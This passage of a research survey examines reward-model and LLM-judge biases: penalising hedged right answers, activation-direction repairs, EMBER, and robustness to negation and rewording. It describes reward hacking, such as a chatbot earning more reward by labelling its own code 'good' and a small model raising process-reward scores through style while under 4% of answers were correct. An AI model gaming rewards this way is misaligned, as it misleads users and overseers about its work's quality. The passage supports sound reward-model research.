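The repaired reward models preferred low confidence on rejected responses, as intended, though they also became less consistent in preferring high confidence on chosen ones. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, a Llama 3 chatbot trained with the original reward model had a calibration error of 22.2 points, meaning its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by that much on average. With the repaired model, the error was 12.1 points, and accuracy hardly changed (77.5% and 77.1%).

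Their second method leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence number from the response, gets a score $\hat r$ for what remains, and compares that with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. If $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Suppose the running average score is 1. A response that scores 3 gets an adjusted reward of 4.6 if its confidence is 0.9, and 1.4 if its confidence is 0.1. A response that scores −1 gets −2.6 with high confidence and 0.6 with low confidence. This method reduced calibration error on CommonsenseQA to 4.6 points. But it treats an above-average score as a sign that the answer is right, so if the reward model overrates a wrong answer, the chatbot gets a higher reward for being confident about it.

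### Right answers ranked below wrong ones

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how five reward models score complete answers with ordinary hedges, which are more common than confidence scores at the end of an answer. Three of the models came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including the Llama version that then led the RewardBench 2 rankings. The fourth came from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and the fifth was the OpenAssistant model from the 2024 study, built on the language model DeBERTa.

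The researchers first set out how an unbiased reward model should rank four kinds of answer, provided that it can do the task. If $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one, and $+U$ marks an expression of uncertainty, then

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

A reward model may lower a right answer's score for hedging, but it should never score that answer below a wrong one. It should not lower a wrong answer's score for hedging, because the hedge warns the reader.

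The test used four sets of questions with known answers, covering mathematics, general knowledge, academic subjects and reasoning. Plain answers began "The answer is", and hedged answers began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The table shows how often each model scored the right answer above a plain wrong one, averaged over the four sets. The figures for plain right answers are calculated from the other results in the paper.

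| Reward model | Right answer plain | Right answer hedged | Fall (points) | Right answer hedged, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B | 72.8% | 45.7% | 27.1 | 72.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 76.2% | 53.1% | 23.1 | 74.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 58.7% | 28.1% | 30.6 | 59.5% |
| Ai2 Llama 8B | 74.7% | 52.1% | 22.6 | 74.5% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 40.1% | 9.4 | 49.1% |

The paper reports an average fall of 22.6%, but the results for individual models show that this figure is in percentage points. When the right answer was hedged, even the best model ranked it first only slightly more often than chance. On the mathematics questions, all five models ranked the unhedged wrong answer first more than half the time.

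The DeBERTa model had the smallest fall, although it gave hedged phrases such low scores in 2024. A hedge seems to affect it less when a complete answer follows than when nothing does. The model was also no better than chance at identifying right answers, so it doesn't meet the condition attached to the ranking.

The reward models made more severe errors when ranking wrong answers, where the hedged version should score higher. Given a wrong mathematics answer with and without a hedge, the Skywork Llama model preferred the hedged version 0.7% of the time. A chatbot trained against it would get more reward for stating wrong answers without a hedge. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was the Ai2 model on PlausibleQA, the general knowledge set, where it preferred hedged wrong answers 63% of the time.

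The preference for plain wording also depended little on whether a model scored the right answer above a wrong one. When the Skywork Llama model scored the wrong answer higher, it still scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the question set.

### Finding the hedging direction and removing it

Fein and colleagues repaired the models without retraining them. Before a reward model scores a text, it represents the whole text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in space. If hedging moves that point in roughly the same direction whatever the answer, researchers can remove that movement and keep most other information.

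The first step is to collect the activations for answers with hedges, $\mathbf{h}^+$, and for the same answers without them, $\mathbf{h}^-$. The researchers took these from the model's last layer at the end of the text. Subtracting one average from the other gives the hedging direction, which is then scaled to length 1:

$$\mathbf{p} = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}^+ - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^-}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{h}}^+ - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^- \rVert}$$

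Averaging over many questions cancels most of what is particular to each one. For a new text with activations $\mathbf{h}$, the product $\mathbf{p}^\top\mathbf{h}$ measures how far the text lies along the hedging direction. The repair subtracts that component before the model calculates its score:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha(\mathbf{p}^\top\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. At $\alpha = 1$ the component disappears, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ half of it remains.

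An invented example with two activations instead of thousands shows the effect. Suppose the reward is the first activation minus twice the second.

| Answer | Activations | Score | Activations after repair | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, plain | (3, 1) | 1 | (1.44, −1.08) | 3.6 |
| Right, hedged | (6, 5) | −4 | (1.44, −1.08) | 3.6 |
| Wrong, hedged | (4, 5) | −6 | (0.16, −0.12) | 0.4 |
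| Wrong, plain | (1, 1) | −1 | (0.16, −0.12) | 0.4 |

The hedged answers average (5, 5) and the plain ones average (2, 1). Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives $\mathbf{p}$ = (0.6, 0.8). The hedged right answer has $\mathbf{h}$ = (6, 5), so $\mathbf{p}^\top\mathbf{h}$ = 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.6. Subtracting 7.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.56, 6.08) from (6, 5) leaves (1.44, −1.08).

Before the repair, the hedged right answer scores 3 points below the plain wrong one. After the repair, it scores 3.2 points above. Hedging no longer affects any score, so the hedged and plain versions of each answer tie, and the scores satisfy the ranking only if ties are allowed. This is because the repair removes the penalty for hedging a right answer but adds no reward for hedging a wrong one. A half-strength repair would reduce the penalty from 5 points to 2.5.

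In real models, hedging seems to lie mostly along one direction in the activations. A simple classifier trained to tell the activations of hedged and plain answers apart had an AUROC between 0.81 and 1.00 across the five models. After the one direction it relied on was removed, a new classifier reached only 0.52 to 0.56, close to chance.

The repair restored accuracy on hedged right answers almost to the level for plain ones (see the last column of the earlier table). The rate at which the Skywork Llama model preferred hedged wrong answers rose from about 5%, on average, to about 60%. This is close to indifference, as expected from the two-activation example, and the model is still far from reliably rewarding a warning.

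### Side effects of the repair

Making a reward model more tolerant of hedges could make it worse at scoring other answers. On RewardBench 2, removing the hedging direction changed the scores of the four newer models by at most 0.6 points. The DeBERTa model fell from 26.4% to 24.2%, but guessing would score about 25%, so its score had little room to fall. The researchers' formal test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, which is generous because about 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

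The direction also carried over to new kinds of text. In 257 cases on RewardBench 2 where the repair changed which response a model preferred, GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty of each response from 1 to 10. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.29 and the previously preferred ones 2.40, a modest shift toward more uncertain responses, as intended.

Results for stated confidence were less consistent. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers, found a separate direction for each level, and removed all three. They measured calibration as the correlation between the confidence label a reward model scored highest and whether the model had picked the right answer.

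| Reward model | No repair | Half strength | Full strength | One and a half times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| Ai2 Llama 8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full strength more than doubled the correlation for Skywork Qwen 8B but cut it by more than 60% for both Llama models. The Llama models had the best calibration to begin with, so their preference for high confidence was partly justified, and removing it completely also removed useful information. Half strength avoided the damage. Developers therefore have to tune $\alpha$ for each reward model, which requires questions with known answers.

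### Hedges and LLM judges

LLM judges have a similar weakness. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a benchmark called EMBER to measure it. In one part, the judge compares 2,000 answers to factual questions with reference answers and decides whether each is right. In the other, the judge sees a correct and an incorrect response to each of 823 instructions and picks the correct one. GPT-4o rewrote the texts to include the hedges and confident phrases that Zhou and colleagues (2024) found chatbots use most often. People then checked that the wording was natural and didn't change whether the answer was right.

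The table shows results for right answers that GPT-4 had written, and for pairs in which the incorrect response was always plain.

| Judge | Right answers accepted, plain | Right answers accepted, confident | Right answers accepted, hedged | Pairs judged correctly, both plain | Pairs judged correctly, right response hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
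| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Hedging reduced every judge's accuracy on the pairs. Confident wording usually reduced it too, but by less. GPT-4 Turbo was a partial exception, since it accepted slightly more right answers when they contained a hedge. Larger models were generally less sensitive, but GPT-4o rejected many hedged right answers even though it was given the reference answer.

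The judges also tended to reject more wrong answers when those answers contained hedges. The smaller Llama correctly rejected 46.8% of plain wrong answers and 87.2% of hedged ones. But it also rejected more than half of the hedged right answers, so the hedges had only made it stricter.

Such errors can reverse a comparison between chatbots. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's responses beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges only to GPT-4o's responses lowered its win rate to 22.8%. But when both responses in an EMBER pair contained hedges, every judge's accuracy stayed within 4 points of its result for two plain responses. The bias therefore distorts comparisons most when one chatbot hedges more than the other.

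Confident or hedged wording barely affected the accuracy of EMBER's human judges. They checked 100 of the factual answers and were right 87.3% of the time on the plain versions, 87.3% on the confident ones and 87.0% on the hedged ones. This is consistent with the evidence of a bias among annotators, because the two groups had different tasks. EMBER's judges decided whether an answer matched a reference, so they could dislike a hedge and still recognise that the answer was right. People who build preference data say which text they like better.

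All five LLM judges date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers tried several other prompting methods, and some helped, but none removed the bias.

### Whether a hedge deserves a lower score

One objection to calling any of this a bias is that hedges carry information. An answer its writer doubts is more likely to be wrong, and even if it is right, the reader may have to check it. On this view, a reward model should score hedged answers lower.

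The human experiments by Zhou and colleagues make it possible to work out roughly how large the penalty should be. People saw only the start of an answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain statements 86% of the time and on hedged ones about 10% of the time. In a later version of the game, relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored nothing. Combining those points with the rates of reliance gives the average value of each kind of answer:

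| Answer | Average points |
|---|---|
| Right, plain | +0.86 |
| Right, hedged | +0.10 |
| Wrong, hedged | −0.10 |
| Wrong, plain | −0.86 |

Fein and colleagues proposed ranking a hedged right answer below a plain right answer but above a plain wrong one. The hedged answer is worth much less than the plain right one, so a reward model may penalise the hedge heavily. But the reward models often ranked plain wrong answers above hedged right ones. The proposed order depends on the stakes. If looking something up took a great deal of effort and mistakes did little harm, a confident guess could be worth more than a hedged right answer.

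Hedges also don't correspond to fixed probabilities. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which people used "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%. People also hedge to be polite, particularly to someone of higher status, so a speaker who has no doubt can still say "You might have misunderstood." A reward model that treated every hedge as an admission of ignorance would misjudge such answers.

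If a reward model doesn't penalize hedging, a chatbot might learn to hedge everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, includes a safeguard against this. Each caption may contain a certain number of uncertain phrases, with more allowed in longer captions, so a single honest doubt isn't penalized. Every phrase above the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so one extra phrase reduces the reward by about 10% and five reduce it by about 39%.

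*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 leading models the option of not answering and told them how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. The models almost never declined, even when the penalty was so high that they would have scored better by declining every question. Declining is a stronger step than hedging, but a reward that favours plain wrong answers over hedged ones would make models even less cautious.

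### Hedges on harmful text

None of the studies described here measures how a hedge changes the score of harmful text. Most of their questions have answers that are either right or wrong. Leng and colleagues used RewardBench, which includes harmful requests, but they don't report results for those requests separately.

Penalising hedged answers is a different fault from failing to penalise harmful ones. If the penalty carried over to dangerous instructions, starting them with "I'm not sure, but" would lower their reward and so wouldn't help an attacker. The penalty would be dangerous when applied to tentative refusals. "I don't think I should help with that" might score below a confident harmful answer, for the same reason that a hedged right answer scores below an unhedged wrong one.

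The penalty for hedging may not carry over to safety judgments, because the effect of softening words seems to depend on what the scorer measures. GPT-4o rejected correct answers that contained hedges, but when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked it which of two answers was safer, it strongly preferred the one that began with an apology. A safety judge might also treat a hedge as a sign of caution and miss the harm that follows. Researchers could test this by scoring the same harmful answers and refusals with a hedge, with a neutral sentence of similar length, and with nothing added.

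## How reward models respond to reversed meaning and to rewording

A reward model's score should change when an edit changes what a response means, for example when adding "not" turns a true answer into a false one. Its ranking of two responses should stay the same when an edit changes only their wording. Wu and colleagues call the first property sensitivity and the second robustness. A model can have one without the other. For example, a model that gave every response the same score would be perfectly robust but completely insensitive.

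In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole response. Rephrasing or padding a mathematical solution usually changed the score by less than 0.1. When they paired solutions with unrelated questions, the score from a Skywork model typically fell by about 0.8, but the score from a Qwen model hardly moved. When they put false assumptions into the reasoning, the Qwen model heavily penalised some solutions but still gave many others high scores.

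### Similar questions with different answers

In *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested sensitivity with "contrast instructions", pairs of questions that look alike but need different answers. One pair asks for the three primary colours in the subtractive colour model (cyan, magenta and yellow) and in the additive model (red, green and blue).

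The researchers built the pairs automatically from four datasets of human preferences, covering question answering, translation, summarising and paraphrasing. They used a language model to measure how similar any two questions were, and kept pairs with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, where 1 means identical. The upper limit was meant to exclude questions that mean the same thing.

A reward model can then fail in two ways. Given a question, the model may score the other question's answer higher than the correct one. Given an answer, the model may score that answer higher when it is paired with the wrong question. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on either test.

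| Judge | Right answer for the question | Right question for the answer | Ordinary preference test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model, 7B | 53.6% | 49.4% | 75.6% |
| Reward model trained on contrast pairs | 64.2% | 62.9% | 76.6% |
| People | 82.8% | 81.7% | not reported |

(The "people" were three of the paper's authors, who voted on 100 examples.)

The standard model scored fairly well on the ordinary test but near chance on the contrast pairs. This is probably because both responses in an ordinary comparison answer the same question, so a model can often pick the better one by how well written it is, without checking that it fits the question. The second column is a less fair test because the Bradley–Terry loss compares scores only within one question, so a model isn't trained on how the scores for two questions should relate.

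To test whether this affects chatbots, Shen and colleagues trained one with the standard reward model and another with the model trained on contrast pairs. Human raters gave the second chatbot 57.8% for usefulness, compared with 50.9% for the first. GPT-4 also scored the second chatbot higher, giving it 3.89 out of 10 on single questions, compared with 3.44 for the first, and 3.18 on longer conversations, compared with 2.39. Factual accuracy hardly changed (49.1% and 50.0%). All of these models are small and date from 2023, and current reward models may do much better on the same pairs.

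### No direct test of negated answers

Contrast instructions mostly differ in words like "subtractive" and "additive" rather than in the presence of "not". No published study appears to have negated correct responses to make them false and counted how often reward models lower their scores.

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) edits the responses in a pair and records which edits reverse the reward model's preference. The same method could test the effect of negation by including it among the edits.

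*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) comes closest to a result, with a single example in which a reward model scored answers to "What is the capital of Italy?" "Rome" scored highest. Adding a wrong detail, as in "Rome, GA", lowered the score. Adding a correct one ("also known as The Eternal City") also lowered it at first, though it partly recovered by the end of the phrase. Some of the penalty for a wrong addition may therefore be a penalty for adding anything, so a test of negation would need to separate the effect of changed meaning from the effect of added words.

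### Asking for the worst thing

Christian and colleagues reversed the question instead of the answer. They used ten reward models to score every token as an answer to questions asking for the "greatest thing ever", the "best" and the "worst". They compared the scores with standard lists that rate words as emotionally positive or negative.

Positive words tended to score higher when the question asked for the greatest or best thing, and negative words tended to score higher when it asked for the worst. The models must therefore have combined the question's polarity with the answer's. If a reward model just added up a weight for each word in the question and the answer, changing "greatest" to "worst" would shift every score by the same amount and leave the answers' ranking unchanged.

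The reward models only partly reversed their rankings of tokens when the question changed from "best" to "worst". Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and some of them, such as fragments of computer code, deserved to. A few scored well on both, including "depends" and "impossible", which avoid the question. The models seem to penalize other words whatever the question. The researchers also searched for the short answers that one of the models scored lowest, and found the name of the same religious group for both "greatest" and "worst". They suspect that harmlessness training is responsible, because identity groups appear often in the responses that annotators reject.

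Visitors to a website that ranks about 7,500 things, people and concepts had put "Black people" at around 200th, whereas the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average.

A word's frequency also affected its score. After the researchers controlled for positive and negative sentiment, eight of the ten models still gave common words higher scores as answers to the "worst" question, while two did so for the "best" question.

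For "best", nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones, but for "worst", only five distinguished more sharply among negative words. Christian and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry may arise because annotators are asked which response is better and never which is worse. If so, reward models may be least precise about harmful text, where precision matters most for safety training.

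*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, used 27 positive and 27 negative versions of the question. Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about achievement, such as "success", higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. Both differences reversed on the negative questions, as they should. But whichever family ranked words for authority, loyalty or sanctity higher as the greatest thing also ranked them higher as the worst. The researchers also found the achievement and relationship preferences in the underlying language models, so a reward model's bias toward particular words partly predates any preference data.

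These experiments swap one adjective for its opposite. They don't include negated questions such as "What is *not* the greatest thing ever?", and Yoon and colleagues found that chat models often get questions of that form wrong.

### Rewording that should leave the ranking alone

For the second requirement, Wu and colleagues took the response pairs in RewardBench and altered them in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some alterations follow a template, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typing errors and paraphrases, and a third group targets programming, mathematics and safety. If $y_w$ is the better response, $y_l$ the worse one, and a tilde marks the altered text, the ranking holds when

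$$r(x,y_w) > r(x,y_l) \quad\text{and}\quad r(\tilde x,\tilde y_w) > r(\tilde x,\tilde y_l)$$

are both true or both false. Comparing rankings is fairer than comparing scores, because an alteration can make both responses uglier and deserve a lower score.

The table shows accuracy before and after six of the alterations for three of the ten models. Two are ordinary reward models, and the third, Skywork Critic, is a language model that names the better response.

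| Alteration | Skywork Llama 8B | Skywork Gemma 27B | Skywork Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a random web address | 92% → 89% | 85% → 83% | 93% → 93% |
| Add empty phrases, some with "not" | 92% → 85% | 85% → 79% | 93% → 92% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 83% → 68% | 92% → 82% |
| Swap the layout of right and wrong mathematics answers | 95% → 73% | 91% → 71% | 97% → 83% |
| Label every line of both programs "bad" | 93% → 93% | 80% → 60% | 99% → 99% |
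| Label the right program "bad" and the wrong one "good" | 93% → 22% | 80% → 39% | 99% → 42% |

The empty phrases come from the stress test by Naik and colleagues. Wu and colleagues add five to each text, chosen at random from "and true is true" and "and false is not true", so nearly every text gains at least one "not". Across the ten models, the effect ranged from a 7-point fall to a 13-point rise. The model that rose also did better with a random Twitter handle added, so the extra text may have helped it for reasons unrelated to negation. Wu and colleagues don't report the two phrases separately, so it is unclear how much effect the "not" had. Still, pointless negation disturbs these reward models far less than it disturbed the inference models of 2018, which lost 23 points.

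The words "good" and "bad" did much more harm. The researchers added a comment to every line of code, which doesn't change what the program does. When they put "bad" on the working program and "good" on the faulty one, eight of the ten models chose the faulty program more than half the time. A user is better off with a working program that has false comments, even though "bad" could be read as the programmer admitting a mistake. A chatbot trained against such a reward model could get higher scores by praising its own work.

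The mathematics result has a simpler explanation. In RewardBench, the right answers always appear in a box and the wrong ones always follow a heading. Models that have learned this pattern can identify the right answer without checking the mathematics, but they lose this advantage when the layouts are swapped.

Paraphrasing is the most worrying alteration in ordinary use because people and chatbots often say the same thing in different words. Paraphrases don't always preserve meaning exactly, so some of the reversed rankings may be correct. The researchers checked only a small sample by hand.

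*RM-Bench* tests whether style outweighs correctness in a reward model's scores. It has about 1,330 prompts, each with right and wrong responses in concise, detailed, and detailed and formatted versions. *AdaJudge* (2026) explains that this gives nine comparisons per prompt, and that the hard ones are those in which the wrong response has the more elaborate style. A Skywork reward model that was then among the best got 70.1% of all comparisons right but only 46.6% of the hard ones, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

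### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then trained their own reward models to give paraphrases similar scores. Their training data contain responses $y$ with human scores $s$, and Llama 3 wrote a paraphrase $\tilde y$ of each response. The loss, averaged over the data, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

The first term penalises a score that differs from the human one. The second, called a regulariser, penalises any gap between the scores of the response and its paraphrase, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The researchers mostly used $\alpha = 10$.

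Suppose people gave a response a score of 3. A model that scores the response 3 and its paraphrase 2 has a loss of 0 + 10 × 1 = 10. A model that scores both 2.5 has a loss of 0.25. Training therefore favours a model that is consistent but slightly wrong over one that scores the original wording exactly right, which may be one reason the method loses some ordinary accuracy.

| RewardBench section | Standard: original → altered | Regularised: original → altered |
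|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

On the two chat sections and on reasoning, the regularised model does worse on the original text and better on the altered text. It is also more robust to alterations other than paraphrasing that were not in its training, such as typing errors.

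Safety is the exception, because the regularised model is less accurate there both before and after the alterations. Its accuracy falls by 5.8 points, compared with 9.2 for the standard model, but mainly because it starts lower. The researchers think safety differs because the training data contain no explicit safety examples. On paraphrased safety items alone, the regularised model probably does better, since it lost 3.9 points and the standard model lost 11.8.

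The regularised model also worked better for best-of-N sampling. When each model selected from 64 responses per prompt, an LLM judge preferred the regularised model's selections to the standard model's in up to 59% of cases.

The regulariser doesn't train the reward model to distinguish "is safe" from "is not safe", because paraphrases are meant to keep the meaning, so the model can learn that distinction only from the human scores. If the paraphrasing model drops a "not" by mistake, the regulariser trains the reward model to ignore the negation.

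### How training magnifies small errors

A reward model that ranks nearly every pair correctly can still do damage in training. The reason lies in a standard formula, which Christian and colleagues set out in their 2026 paper. If a chatbot gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ before training, then training against a reward $r$ pushes that probability towards

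$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

Here $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\beta$ sets how hard training pursues the reward, as opposed to keeping the chatbot close to its original behaviour. Dividing the formula for one response $a$ by the formula for another response $b$ removes $Z_x$:

$$\frac{\pi_r(a \mid x)}{\pi_r(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(b \mid x)}\; e^{\beta\,(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}$$

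The difference in reward is in the exponent, so its effect grows quickly. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers contain some phrase, and the reward model scores those answers half a point too high but otherwise gives every answer the same score. The phrase ends up in 1.6% of answers with $\beta = 1$, 11% with $\beta = 5$, and 60% with $\beta = 10$.

A benchmark could easily miss this error. If right answers usually score 2 points above wrong ones, an extra half point for a phrase doesn't change which answer in such a pair scores higher. Wu and colleagues found that some of their alterations hardly affected accuracy but changed the scores drastically, and warn that this could destabilise training.

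Picking the highest-scoring of many responses has a similar effect without any training. If 1% of responses contain the overrated phrase, a batch of 64 has a 47% chance of including at least one, and the phrase raises that response's score, making it more likely to be picked.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward that accidentally favored particular words. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI traced the increase to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this reward tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" above responses to the same task without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

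As mentions of goblins rose during training with the Nerdy instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. Some of the model's responses then became training examples, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had picked up the habit too.

Goblins are easy to notice and mostly harmless. If a reward slightly favoured unhedged wrong answers, that preference could spread in the same way, and users would find the result harder to notice.

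Tiwari and colleagues deliberately produced a more serious case by training a small language model on competition mathematics with only a process reward model's scores as feedback. The reward rose above 0.9 out of 1, while fewer than 4% of the answers were correct. They attribute about 43% of the increase in reward to style. When trained against the Skywork reward model, the language model learned to write elaborate but faulty reasoning. When trained against the Qwen reward model, it learned to write very little, which left few steps that could be wrong. The problems were probably too hard for a model of that size, so it had little chance of earning the reward by solving them.

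A bigger reward model is only a partial defence. Tiwari and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues, who found that larger reward models delay, but don't prevent, the point at which further training makes the real results worse.

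## Testing and training with minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one small edit, so any difference between their scores must come from that edit. Researchers use minimal pairs to test whether a classifier responds to meaning or wording. They also add the pairs to training data so that wording alone no longer predicts the label.

### Building the pairs

A test of polarity needs some edits that change the right label and others that leave it alone. This invented set starts from one insult:

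| Text | Edit | Right label | Likely reason for a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are an idiot. | none | harmful | the classifier misses plain insults |
| You are not an idiot. | negate the insult | harmless | it ignores the negation |
| It isn't raining. You are an idiot. | add an irrelevant negation | harmful | it gives "not" too much weight |
| It is raining. You are an idiot. | add a neutral sentence | harmful | any extra text can change its verdict |

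The last row is a control. If the classifier misses the insult after either remark about rain, the negation isn't the cause. Feng and colleagues used controls like this to show that refusals, not just added text, caused errors in WildGuard.

The same design would work for reward models, which researchers have yet to test properly on negated answers. They would make two copies of a true answer, adding a "not" that makes one copy false and a word or two that leave the other true. The reward model should score the false copy clearly lower.

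Language models can be poor at making these edits. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) asked Llama 2 and GPT-4 to add or remove negation in Wikipedia sentences without changing anything else. The models kept making other changes that preserved the original meaning, perhaps because their training discourages false statements. The researchers instead wrote grammar rules that turn "went" into "did not go" and "some" into "any". These rules correctly reversed the polarity of 96 of the 100 sentences the researchers checked.

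Negating a sentence doesn't always change its label. Adding "not" to an abusive comment may leave it abusive, which is why the test of the Perspective wrapper was unreliable. Judges who don't know the intended label should therefore label each edited text, and researchers should drop the pairs on which the judges disagree.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner et al., 2020) recommends that a dataset's creators write the edits themselves, because they know best what it is meant to test. The paper also advises against checking a model's answers while writing the edits, because that would tailor the test to that model's mistakes. It reports that one person can produce roughly 1,000 good examples in about a week.

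### Scoring whole pairs

Gardner and colleagues give credit only when a model gets every text in a set right, a measure they call contrast consistency. Suppose a classifier judges 100 pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless text:

| Verdicts | Pairs | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Flags both texts | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Flags neither text | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Flags only the harmless text | 5 | 5 | 5 |

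The classifier gets 77.5% of the texts right but only 60% of the pairs. Neither score separates misses from false alarms. The miss rate is 10% and the false alarm rate is 35%, so the classifier's main fault is ignoring edits that make a text harmless.

Results on CondaQA, the set of questions about passages with negation, show how large the gap can be. Crowd workers made three edited versions of each passage by paraphrasing the negated sentence, changing what the negation applied to, and removing the negation. According to figures that Rezaei and Blanco reproduce, RoBERTa answered 54.1% of the questions correctly, but only 13.6% correctly for the original passage and all three edited versions. It was right on both the original and the paraphrase 51.6% of the time, but on both the original and the version without negation only 27.2% of the time. A model that often gives the same answer whatever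 the edit would be expected to produce this pattern.

### Revised film reviews

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) made the idea of training on such edits widely known with *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They asked crowd workers to rewrite IMDb film reviews so that each gave the opposite verdict, stayed coherent and contained no unnecessary changes. Each revision took about five minutes and cost $0.65. The researchers read all the revisions, rejected about 2%, and kept 2,440 pairs.

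There are many ways to reverse a review's sentiment. When two people revised the same review, their changes overlapped by only about a quarter. Some edits were subtler than negation, such as changing a "fantastic" world to one "supposed to be fantastic".

The table shows accuracy for a simple classifier that ignores word order and for BERT.

| Training reviews | Simple: original | Simple: revised | BERT: original | BERT: revised |
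|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 revised | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 revised | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

With the same number of training reviews, including revisions greatly improved accuracy on revised reviews and lowered it by less than two points on original ones. Revisions help because editors leave irrelevant words alone. The word "horror" is more common in unfavourable reviews, so a classifier can learn to treat it as a sign of an unfavourable verdict. When an editor makes such a review favourable, "horror" usually stays, so the word no longer predicts the verdict.

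BERT could tell revised reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time, so some of the gain may come from learning the editors' habits. But BERT also improved on unrevised text, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets.

The simple classifier scored 87.3% on these pairs even though it can't identify what a "not" applies to. Most of the edits must have changed the words enough for it to predict the verdict from the words alone. A high score on pairs like these therefore doesn't show that a model handles negation.

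Gardner and colleagues used edited texts only for testing. They built contrast sets for ten datasets, including IMDb reviews, and found that models did up to 25% worse on them than on the original tests. They stress that a contrast set can reveal a fault but can't prove that a model has none, because nobody can write every possible edit.

Training pairs may not need to be strictly minimal. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), training on machine-written revisions with larger changes gave better results than training on the crowd workers' revisions for most other kinds of sentiment data, but worse results on tests that people had written.

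### When edited data make negation errors worse

Edited examples teach a model about the features that the editors changed but can make it neglect others. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, sorted edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. Every training set was the same size.

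| Edits in the training data | Tested on negation edits | Tested on replaced words | Tested on replaced phrases |
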